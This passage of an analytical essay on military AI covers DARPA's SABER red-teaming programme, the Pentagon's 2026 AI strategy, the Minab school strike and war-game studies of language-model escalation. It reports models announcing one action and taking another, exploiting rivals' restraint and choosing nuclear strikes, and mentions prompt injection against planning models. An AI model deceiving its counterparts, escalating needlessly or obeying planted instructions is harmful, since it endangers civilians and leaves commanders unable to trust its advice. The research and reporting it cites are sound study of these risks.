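The two contracts total $7.9 million, or about 0.3% of the $2.3 billion that CSIS reports as the 2027 request for Maven and a related network. They may be only part of SABER's cost, and finding weaknesses should cost much less than buying equipment. But repairs would cost extra. Asked whether SABER covered defence as well as attack, DARPA answered that it "is not interested in defense." The red team will give feedback to the teams that own the systems, but those teams will have to find the money to act on it.

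SABER also leaves out language models, so it won't examine the planted instructions that could mislead a system such as Maven. DARPA is focusing on smaller models that classify what a sensor detects, because it expects these to be widespread in military equipment soon. But it welcomes methods of attacking enemy drones that use AI. The same toolkit could help the United States attack other countries' AI, which gives the Pentagon a reason to fund it even if nobody fixes the weaknesses it finds in American systems.

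DARPA also hopes that testing will speed up adoption. In its call for proposals, DARPA warns that known weaknesses may make the military less willing to use AI, and Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the Army must trust unmanned ground vehicles before it deploys them on a large scale. If he is right, testing will get usable vehicles to the Army sooner than skipping the tests and losing soldiers' trust would. The Patriot batteries that US forces took offline in 2003 are an example of how the military can lose the use of a weapon when it skips tests and loses trust.

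### What a pass would be worth

As with defences for image classifiers, a failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, which proves that a weakness exists. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a vehicle has a weakness an enemy could exploit with few resources, and that the red team would find such a weakness 70% of the time. If the red team finds nothing, the chance falls to about 23%. If the red team would find such a weakness only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 41%. A pass therefore means little unless the buyer knows how good the red team is, which is a reason for DARPA to measure the red team's skill.

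Even an excellent red team can find only weaknesses to the kinds of attack it tries. SABER excludes techniques classified above Secret and attacks on the vehicle that bypass the AI. A foreign intelligence service has no such limits, and it can start searching after the Americans have finished and continue for years. The image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already survived their designers' own attacks.

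Whenever a model changes, a red team's overall assessment of it goes out of date, but some findings remain useful, such as a list of attacks that every future version must withstand.

A buyer also has to decide how much testing is enough. The National Academies, in a study for the Air Force, say that this depends as much on a system's users as on its developers and testers, and that users will compare the system with the equipment they had before AI. By that standard, soldiers might accept an autonomous supply lorry that an enemy can sometimes stop if the old one needed a driver and often came under fire. They would probably want far more testing of a weapon that an enemy might turn against them.

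### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). Its central claim is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins." Hegseth told officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly are greater than those of "imperfect alignment," a phrase he didn't define. In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its designers intended, but officials also use the word for agreement among offices.

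The orders are more specific:

- The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office must arrange for the newest commercial models to enter service within 30 days of their public release. This becomes a primary criterion for buying models.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including data sharing, contracting, security approvals, and test and evaluation.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, so its testing rules could in principle be among them.
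- The AI office must measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what it contributes to missions. Decisions about future money will depend mainly on usage and mission impact.

None of these measures covers performance under attack. Until an enemy attacks, a robust tool that makes a few more ordinary errors than its rival will probably attract fewer users and less money. The official in the earlier example who chose as if *q* were 0 would do well under this system.

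Hegseth went further in a speech at SpaceX a few days later, saying that the department now treats barriers in areas such as testing as "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He may have meant only slow or duplicated tests, but no comparable order requires a minimum amount of testing.

Scharre predicted that a military afraid of falling behind would cut testing first. The 2026 strategy fits that prediction better than the Osprey did, because Hegseth gives the race as his reason for going faster and lists testing among the obstacles. However, the strategy is only an instruction and doesn't show how many tests programmes have skipped.

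The Pentagon had already reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials of major weapons, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He said the cut would remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, so rivalry was at most part of the reason. Bastian had named the office as one of SABER's partners, and having fewer staff will make it harder for the office to turn DARPA's methods into routine tests.

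### Whether fast updates can replace testing

The strategy presents speed itself as protection against an enemy. Hegseth wants to put AI in operators' hands, collect their feedback within days and keep "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt." As in the earlier example of a captured copy, an attack is useless if the next update arrives before the attack is ready.

The marines' game supports part of this, since one day of free play with inventive users revealed a failure that six days of recording had not. A force that quickly gave troops new tools and let them try to break those tools might learn more than it would from a long formal test. Two of the strategy's projects could serve this purpose. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with and against AI, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations to stay ahead of enemies that use AI.

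But testing doesn't have to slow down updates, because testers can examine the next version while troops use the current one. The force can still update every month even if each version spends several weeks in testing. Whether this helps an enemy depends on when the enemy can start to study the model.

Suppose developers finish a new version every 30 days, each version stays in service for 30 days, and an enemy with a copy needs 20 days to build an attack. The table gives the share of a version's time in service during which it is open to attack.

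| When the enemy gets a copy | Five days of testing | Twenty days of testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the version enters service | 33% | 33% |
| When developers finish it, because they release it publicly | 50% | 100% |

An extra 15 days of testing can be disastrous for a public model, because the enemy has an attack ready on the day the model enters service, but the delay doesn't help the enemy when the model is secret and inside a weapon. Hegseth's push for speed therefore makes the most sense for commercial language models. Even so, the 30 days he allows would be too slow in this example, since the enemy needs only 20 to prepare an attack. The Pentagon could avoid most of the problem by testing commercial models before their public release, if the companies agreed.

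The table also assumes that every update defeats the previous attack, and this assumption is the weakest part of the case for speed. Hegseth writes that frontier models are becoming "more robust every day", but in the competition that Zou and colleagues reported, more capable models were hardly more resistant to attack. Fast updates work best when a red team has found a flaw to fix, as researchers did for KataGo's developer, so cutting tests could make the updates less useful.

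Speed does not protect against failures that occur without an enemy. The Air Force program would have been just as wrong about missiles seen from above even if no opponent had adapted to it. Feedback from operators might have revealed the problem within days, but only if they had another way to check what was on the ground.

### The argument for strict thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that lower safety standards would weaken the United States. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and they wrote before Hegseth's strategy. Their argument has four steps:

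1. Engineers developed safety methods to keep critical systems working, so those methods cover reliability and robustness as well as the prevention of accidents.
2. The methods depend on a threshold for acceptable risk, which society should set for each use.
3. AI companies have replaced these thresholds with general tests of capability and with loosely defined "red-teaming", and they justify the change by pointing to a race with China.
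4. The military may then approve systems that fail in combat or that enemies can exploit.

The first step restates the complementarity claim in engineering terms. Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate the second with safety integrity levels, an established scale for protective systems. A system may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and no more than 0.01% at the highest. The Air Force program was wrong about 75% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the scale applies to functions such as emergency shutdown rather than recognising targets, but it gives an idea of how far an experimental system can be from ordinary engineering standards.

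They also answer the claim that a race leaves no time for safety. American engineers worked out the first formal risk thresholds for nuclear technology during the Cold War arms race with the Soviet Union. One pioneer, Chauncey Starr, had worked on the atomic bomb. This shows that a state can set strict standards while it competes. It is weaker evidence that such standards help a state win, because the thresholds they cite from Starr were for civilian nuclear power, where no enemy was trying to cause a failure.

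Their criticism of red-teaming as "a weak substitute" for established testing applies only partly to SABER, because they mostly mean the practice of prompting a language model until it produces something harmful. SABER imitates an enemy's attacks on a particular vehicle in the field, which is closer to the operational testing they want. But SABER doesn't set a threshold for acceptable performance, so if DARPA finds that a printed pattern slows a vehicle by a quarter, somebody else will have to decide whether that is acceptable.

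The fourth step has the least evidence. Khlaaf and Myers West give good reasons to expect that enemies will exploit weak systems, including that commercial and military models share a supply chain. But their main wartime example is Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, where the harm they describe fell on civilians. They don't identify a battle that a force lost because its AI had passed a test that was too weak. Hegseth's strategy also cites no case in which a faster update defeated an enemy's attack on AI.

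The two sides agree that alignment shouldn't be the main concern. Hegseth considers it less urgent than speed, while Khlaaf and Myers West think talk of alignment has distracted people from asking whether a system works.

### A supplier's doubts about its own product

Reliability was also an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The January strategy required contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. The Pentagon's public case was mainly about who should decide which lawful uses to allow, so it didn't really address his argument about reliability.

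Companies rarely understate how well their products work, which makes the warning more credible. But Anthropic also wanted to justify a restriction it supported on other grounds, and its warning was general, with no failure rate for any particular task. SABER won't provide one either, because it excludes the kind of model Anthropic makes.

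## The Minab school strike: civilian deaths that no enemy deception caused

SABER's red team looks for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, but an out-of-date entry in a US database seems to have been enough to cause the best-known American targeting error of the 2026 war on Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, calls the strike the deadliest US targeting error for children this century.

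The Pentagon has not admitted responsibility. Most of the public evidence about the cause comes from satellite images and from officials who spoke anonymously.

### An old military record and a working school

The school building used to be part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. A 2013 satellite image shows the school and the base in one compound, but a 2016 image shows a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a CNN report. By 2018, the site had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The Associated Press found that online maps labelled the school and that it had its own website, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for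 deadly strike on Iran school* (2026).

The US target record still listed the site as a Guard facility. American staff had several chances to correct it:

1. In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and logged a note about them, but in a system that had no connection to the main intelligence database used for targeting.
2. The Pentagon's software for developing targets repeatedly warned users to check old intelligence again. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency".
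3. Officers at Central Command, which ran the war, created the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. This comes from a New York Times report summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).
4. Staff loaded the site into Maven, the platform that ranks targets and matches them with weapons, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.
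5. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. With Maven, staff could do work on target lists in several minutes that used to take hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that haste, gaps in the data, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI together led to the error.

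### How firm the evidence is

Five days after the strike, Reuters reported that US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Its two sources, both officials, did not rule out new evidence that would clear the United States (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). On 11 March, the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that outdated data had caused the mistake. Two sources gave Reuters a similar account the same day (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*).

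In conclusions published on 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission agreed that US forces were responsible but gave a different reason for the strike. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's view that the US relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site and didn't verify it adequately. Both accounts could be true, since an old record of a military building would make a report of a commander there easier to believe.

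| Claim | Who makes it | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US missiles hit the school | Preliminary US finding, according to the press; the UN mission | Well supported, but the US has not admitted it |
| Outdated data led to the strike | Unnamed sources in several news reports | Well supported |
| Officials ignored warnings to recheck old data | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN | From a single outlet |
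| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials in the US investigation | Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| The US thought a commander was there | The UN mission | Differs from the press accounts |

The timing is also uncertain. According to some reports, two strikes hit the school 40 minutes apart, a gap that might have given operators time to notice what they had hit. A munitions specialist who examined images for Reuters thought the strikes on the school and the base were simultaneous or nearly so.

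An official account could settle much of this. The Straits Times reported in October (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*) that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the investigation's report until at least after the 3 November elections, although officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have released it by early December.

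### The death toll

| Source | Total dead | Children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airwars, a research group that documents civilian casualties | 157 identified, perhaps up to 168 | 123 identified |
| Public prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, March | Not given | 150 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most of them |
| Iranian state media, in another report | 182 | 168 |
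| Iranian authorities, to the New York Times in March | At least 175 | Not given |

Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* has the best supported figures, because the group established victims' names from open sources. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks down the prosecutor's total, which is almost the same. The figure of 168 children may have started as a total for all the dead and been applied to children alone in later reports.

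Outsiders had trouble checking these numbers. Human Rights Watch (2026) could not safely speak with witnesses or families because of Iran's internet shutdown. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand doubted the official toll, partly because some local people said 65 boys had died at what reports called a girls' school. The prosecutor later counted 73 boys and 47 girls, so the school evidently taught both.

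### People, old data and software

Sources in Albergotti's Semafor report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), blamed people for the strike, although early suspicion fell on AI. According to the report, the US has built its lists of fixed targets over decades, and military lawyers examine them. Reviewers look at the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new images pixel by pixel. Reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to ask. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school.

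That argument supports a tool that nobody seems to have used on this target, and it doesn't rule out fault in the software that planners did use. Officials in the investigation later told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding faults in it. If both statements are accurate, staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had not built it to perform. Both sides have an interest in their version, since officers would rather share the blame with a contractor and Palantir wants to keep selling Maven.

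David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that a person made the final decision at Minab and that AI helped with the targeting, according to NDTV Profit's *NDTV World Summit 2026 Day 2 Live Updates* (2026). His account is compatible with all the others, but a person who approves a target without time to examine it adds little protection.

The staff cuts made this worse, but the number of targets would have been a problem anyway. Suppose a civilian-harm review takes four hours and reviewers work ten hours a day. Central Command's former team of ten could review 25 sites a day, and its one remaining member two or three. Even the full team would have needed 40 days to review 1,000 targets, so it would have had to start early or review only the riskiest sites. A school next to a naval base might have been one of them, though Bloomberg's sources couldn't say whether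 a review would have raised doubts about Minab.

### Whether this was a targeted failure

The strike doesn't appear to have been a targeted failure, because no public evidence suggests that Iran did anything to make the school look military. Its fence, painted walls and website made it easier to recognise as a school. Zand told Fox News that the school was for the children of Guard navy personnel, and saw its location as evidence that Iran uses civilians as shields. A school beside a base does put pupils in danger, but the Americans seem to have been wrong about what the building was, and the UN mission found no evidence of military use.

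Protection against deception would probably not have changed the outcome. Even if Maven's detectors had correctly identified every disguised object and its language models had ignored every planted instruction, the database would still have listed the school as a Guard facility. A 2013 image of the compound would have passed any test for tampering because it was genuine.

Robustness to changes that no enemy caused would have helped, and some measures provide both kinds.

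| Measure | Protects against deception | Would have helped at Minab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training detectors on disguises | Yes | No |
| Blocking planted instructions | Yes | No |
| Comparing independent sources | Yes | Probably, since maps and a website identified the school |
| Checking old records again after a set time | Sometimes | Probably |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | Sometimes | Possibly |

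A military that fears only deception has good reason to buy the first two measures, which would have left the pupils just as exposed.

### Why an attacker loses little

An opponent wants attacks to miss its launchers, ships and aircraft. An attacker whose missile hits a school wastes a weapon but may still win the battle easily. At Minab, according to Amnesty International, guided weapons also hit 12 structures inside the Guard compound, so the error hardly interfered with the attack on the base.

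Suppose a list of 1,000 targets includes 50 decoys and two schools, and each target gets one missile. Finding the decoys would save 50 missiles, and finding the schools would save two. A commander who counted only missiles would value finding the decoys 25 times as much as finding the schools, even if each school had 150 people inside.

Some precautions against deception could increase the danger to civilians. An army that expects an enemy to disguise launchers as civilian objects may train its software or analysts to discount civilian appearances. They would then give less weight to playground markings as evidence that a building is a school. Nobody has reported this problem at Minab.

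### When an enemy wants the mistake

Opponents sometimes have a reason to cause civilian deaths. An enemy could transmit military radio traffic from a school, or leave documents describing it as a headquarters, and then film the aftermath of the strike. That would be a targeted failure, and software that detected the trick would protect the pupils and the attacker's reputation.

The UN mission's claim about a commander matters because if somebody in Iran had planted that intelligence, Minab would have been a targeted failure after all. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone did. Planting it would also have made little sense if Zand is right about whose children attended the school.

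Sheltering among civilians is more common than such a provocation. During the war, Central Command warned Iranian civilians that their government was launching weapons from heavily populated areas. A force that can tell a launcher from the flats beside it can attack where a less accurate force would have to hold its fire or kill the residents. The accuracy that protects civilians then also helps the force win, at least if it would otherwise have held its fire.

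Iran also exploited the Minab strike politically, whoever caused it. State television showed the funerals. In November, President Masoud Pezeshkian held the US and Israel responsible for "168 murdered children", as quoted in *Pezeshkian Vows Iran Will Never Forget Minab School Attack* by the partisan outlet Al-Ahed News. The Iranian Embassy in Finland published a legal argument that the attackers had targeted the school itself. Iran therefore gained something from an error that it apparently did nothing to cause. How much the US lost is hard to measure, because it depends on how far such accusations reduced support for the war at home and abroad.

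### Fresh data and honest confidence

Up-to-date records help an attacker both find military targets and avoid civilians. In NDTV's *Should Machines Decide Who Lives And Dies In A War?*, Petraeus gives "95 per cent certain, no civilians" as the kind of rule a commander might set. Software could apply such a rule by assigning lower confidence to older records.

Suppose that 1% of military sites change to civilian use each year. If a record was certainly right when an analyst made it, the probability that it was still right would fall below 95% after a little over five years without a check, and to about 90% after ten. The Minab record had been wrong for about ten years, so an analyst would have had to recheck it under even a crude rule that set the limit at 95%. The same check would also save missiles by revealing bases that had closed or moved.

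A threshold for each target doesn't limit the total number of mistakes. If 1,000 targets all barely met the 95% standard, about 50 of them would be wrong. A force that uses AI to strike more targets needs a stricter standard to keep the number of errors constant.

After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that look for reasons to disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. This is the best evidence from Minab for complementarity, though the source is anonymous and Maven did not have the tools when the school was hit.

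Getting better data also takes time, and the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Every extra check risked giving Iran time to move its weapons. If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon's software already recommended a check and officials chose speed, so they might have done the same with a better warning.

### Law, investigation, allies and public opinion

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether or not a mistake would harm the attacker. The UN mission concluded that the US had acted recklessly and that the strike was a war crime. Its findings aren't binding, and the White House and State Department rejected them, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. An Iranian vice president said in November that Tehran was also pursuing legal action in the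 US and four European countries, as Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran* reports.

The best information about the error comes from leaks from the Pentagon's investigation. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead it, and he promised to share the truth. By comparison, the Army finished its report on an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, the day after Minab. It briefed at least three of the families in mid-November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. That report isn't public either, but American families can pressure the Army in ways that Iranian families can't.

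Allies have had little visible effect. Some sent representatives to Central Command's October symposium on reducing civilian harm. No ally is reported to have reduced its support because of the strike.

Public opinion has had its effect mainly through Congress. More than 120 Democratic members wrote to Hegseth in March to question the use of AI in the strikes, and more than 70 wrote again in October about civilian casualties. In September, Thomas Massie, a Republican, cited Minab in a resolution to impeach Hegseth. The plan to delay the report until after the elections suggests that officials expected some voters to care about it.

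A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft is also meant to force the report's release. The House bill's 30 days would start only when the Pentagon considered the report complete, and in October a Pentagon official still described the investigation as ongoing.

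## Language models that escalate in simulated crises

The error at Minab did little to weaken the American attack, but if an error pushed two nuclear powers into a war neither wanted, both could lose almost everything. Because language models already propose courses of action to commanders, researchers have put them in charge of imaginary countries in war games to see how often they escalate, meaning they take steps that make a conflict larger or more violent. The models escalate often enough to be worrying, although the rules of the games explain some of the escalation. Making the models harder to deceive would prevent only some of it.

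### Eight nations run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single language model play eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the model wrote private reasoning for each nation and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. A second language model described the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three opening situations: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start.

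They scored each action by severity. De-escalation counted as −2, posturing as 4, non-violent escalation as 12, violence as 28 and a nuclear strike as 60. A nation's score for the day was the sum. These are the results for the neutral start:

| Model | Violent actions (non-nuclear) | Nuclear actions | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
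| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

GPT-4-Base lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once generated the words "We have it! Let's use it" to justify a nuclear attack. No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 days, and escalation rose by more than 50% in a single turn in some runs. The researchers found no predictable pattern in these jumps.

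The score can mislead a buyer who simply picks the lowest. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest average in the table, although it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 used no violence but scored more than twice as high, because the score adds up actions and GPT-4 took about three times as many, including a lot of posturing.

The prompts also mattered. They told the models that their actions had real-world consequences and gave some nations the goal of changing the world order, so even the neutral start contained a conflict. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did too little testing without conflicting goals. Their simulation also had no human staff and no delay between an order and its effect, so it can't show what would happen if an officer read a model's advice and had time to reject it.

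### A comparison with human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts. In a game, 214 national-security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams in the same game.

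GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The researchers measured aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. The models became more aggressive when they wrote out a discussion among the team members before choosing. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, but GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. All three models were also more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. Lamparth and colleagues claim only that the models "can be" significantly more aggressive than people, though later summaries sometimes report that they were.

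Adding the president's priorities to the prompt made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. That priority came last, after protecting American lives and limiting damage to the ships, which may explain the effect. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any model. A commander therefore can't assume that a model will show restraint because its instructions tell it to.

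The game lasted only two moves, and the choices in the first did not affect the second, so no team had to deal with escalation it had started. The experts might also have been either more or less cautious in a real crisis.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, ran much longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder with hidden values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

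| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

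The 95% probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. On the ladder, a threat against cities (850) ranks above an actual strike on a military target (450). If Payne counted every action above 450, as the label suggests, the figure includes games in which a side only made threats. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used the same percentage for signalling, a figure Payne also reports for both sides together.

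The rules rewarded escalation as well. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. In a real war between nuclear powers, the victim could probably still retaliate, and leaving this out of the game removed much of the reason for restraint.

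Some briefings also encouraged escalation. One told the players that an enemy attack was imminent and that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate". Another said that "all options must be considered" if the alternative was the destruction of the regime. All three all-out nuclear wars occurred in games with these two briefings. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios.

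Some of the escalation happened by chance. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. This happened both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, after it had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games, and Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* mistook them for the models' own choices. If both sides stay at nuclear levels for ten turns, with a 10% risk per action, there is an 88% chance of at least one accident. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the effect of this rule on headlines about the study.

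### A later test with far fewer nuclear strikes

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), at CSIS and the company Scale AI, instead tested models without an opponent to beat or territory to win. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, they wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers about escalation, and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

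This suggests that Payne's rules and briefings contributed to his results, but Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each side had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, 48% of 16-turn games would include at least one use. A model that looks restrained in a single answer could therefore still be dangerous in a long crisis.

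The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The language of the prompt can matter too, since *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

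Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. People may often be more cautious than the models. Participants in the NATO workshop preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to missiles, though in a different scenario. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two nuclear powers and argue that nobody yet knows why models escalate. Until somebody does, developers can't be sure that training which works in one game will work in another, or in a real crisis.

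### Why enemies seldom punish escalation

The models in these studies escalated without anyone deceiving them. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) likewise worry that AI could speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information, without any malicious intent. The argument about enemies doesn't fit this danger well, because a war that ruins both sides is not a failure an enemy would try to cause, and an enemy would rather face a rival that backs down too easily.

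In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Other models exploited this pattern, escalating because they predicted it would not respond. A developer who wanted to protect GPT-5.2 from such opponents would make it more willing to escalate, so pressure from an enemy can make a model more dangerous.

Experience is unlikely to correct a model's tendency to escalate. Suppose two nuclear powers have a serious crisis once every ten years, and a flawed advisory model raises the chance of war in each crisis from 2% to 4%. Even with the flawed model, the chance of at least one war would not reach one half until 17 crises had passed, which would take 170 years. By contrast, an army whose drones attack decoys can discover the problem within days. Simulations can provide more practice, but a model trained in a game that rewards escalation may learn to escalate.

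### When somebody wants the escalation

Sometimes an opponent gains when its rival escalates. A state might want its rival to overreact so that the rival loses its allies, or so that the state's own attack looks like self-defence. In one of Payne's games between two copies of Claude, the copy playing an unpredictable leader aimed to keep its rival guessing, "potentially causing them to overreact."

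A third party could also profit from a war between two others. An armed group might fake an attack by one of its enemies on the other, or use prompt injection to make a planning model falsely report such an attack. The group wouldn't share the losses, so the danger of mutual destruction wouldn't deter it.

False signals could also reach a rival's warning system directly. A state would rarely want to convince a nuclear power that missiles were coming, but a third party might. A state planning a real attack might instead cause many small false alarms so that operators would ignore the real alarm.

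These are targeted failures, and a system that recognised the deception would make war less likely. Payne's first-strike briefing, which reported an imminent attack, gives some idea of what a successful false warning might do. The models didn't always respond by attacking; in one game, Claude reasoned that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. But Payne didn't test whether a model could tell a false warning from a true one.

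### Believing a genuine offer of peace

Resistance to deception can also make war more likely, because a system that has learned to distrust an enemy may ignore a genuine signal of restraint. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival wants to end a crisis. A sincere rival would send a message offering to stop 80% of the time, and an insincere one would send the same message as a bluff 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an offer is sincere:

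(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%.

If developers trained the system on so many bluffs that it used 60% as the chance of an insincere rival sending the message, its estimate of the chance of sincerity would be only 36%. A commander who stops an attack only if the offer is probably sincere would stop with the earlier estimate and continue with this one.

In 100 such crises, accepting every offer would end 24 of them and let the rival fool the commander 14 times, while rejecting every offer would prevent both outcomes. Accepting is the better policy unless being fooled is more than about 1.7 times as bad as missing a genuine offer.

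The suspicious system might still turn out to be right. If a rival learns that the other side believes its messages, it has a reason to bluff more often, which could raise the true rate of bluffing from 20% to 60%. In Payne's games, the models' actions matched their announcements only about 70% of the time, so some distrust made sense. The games can't show how a model would treat a real concession, because no model made one.

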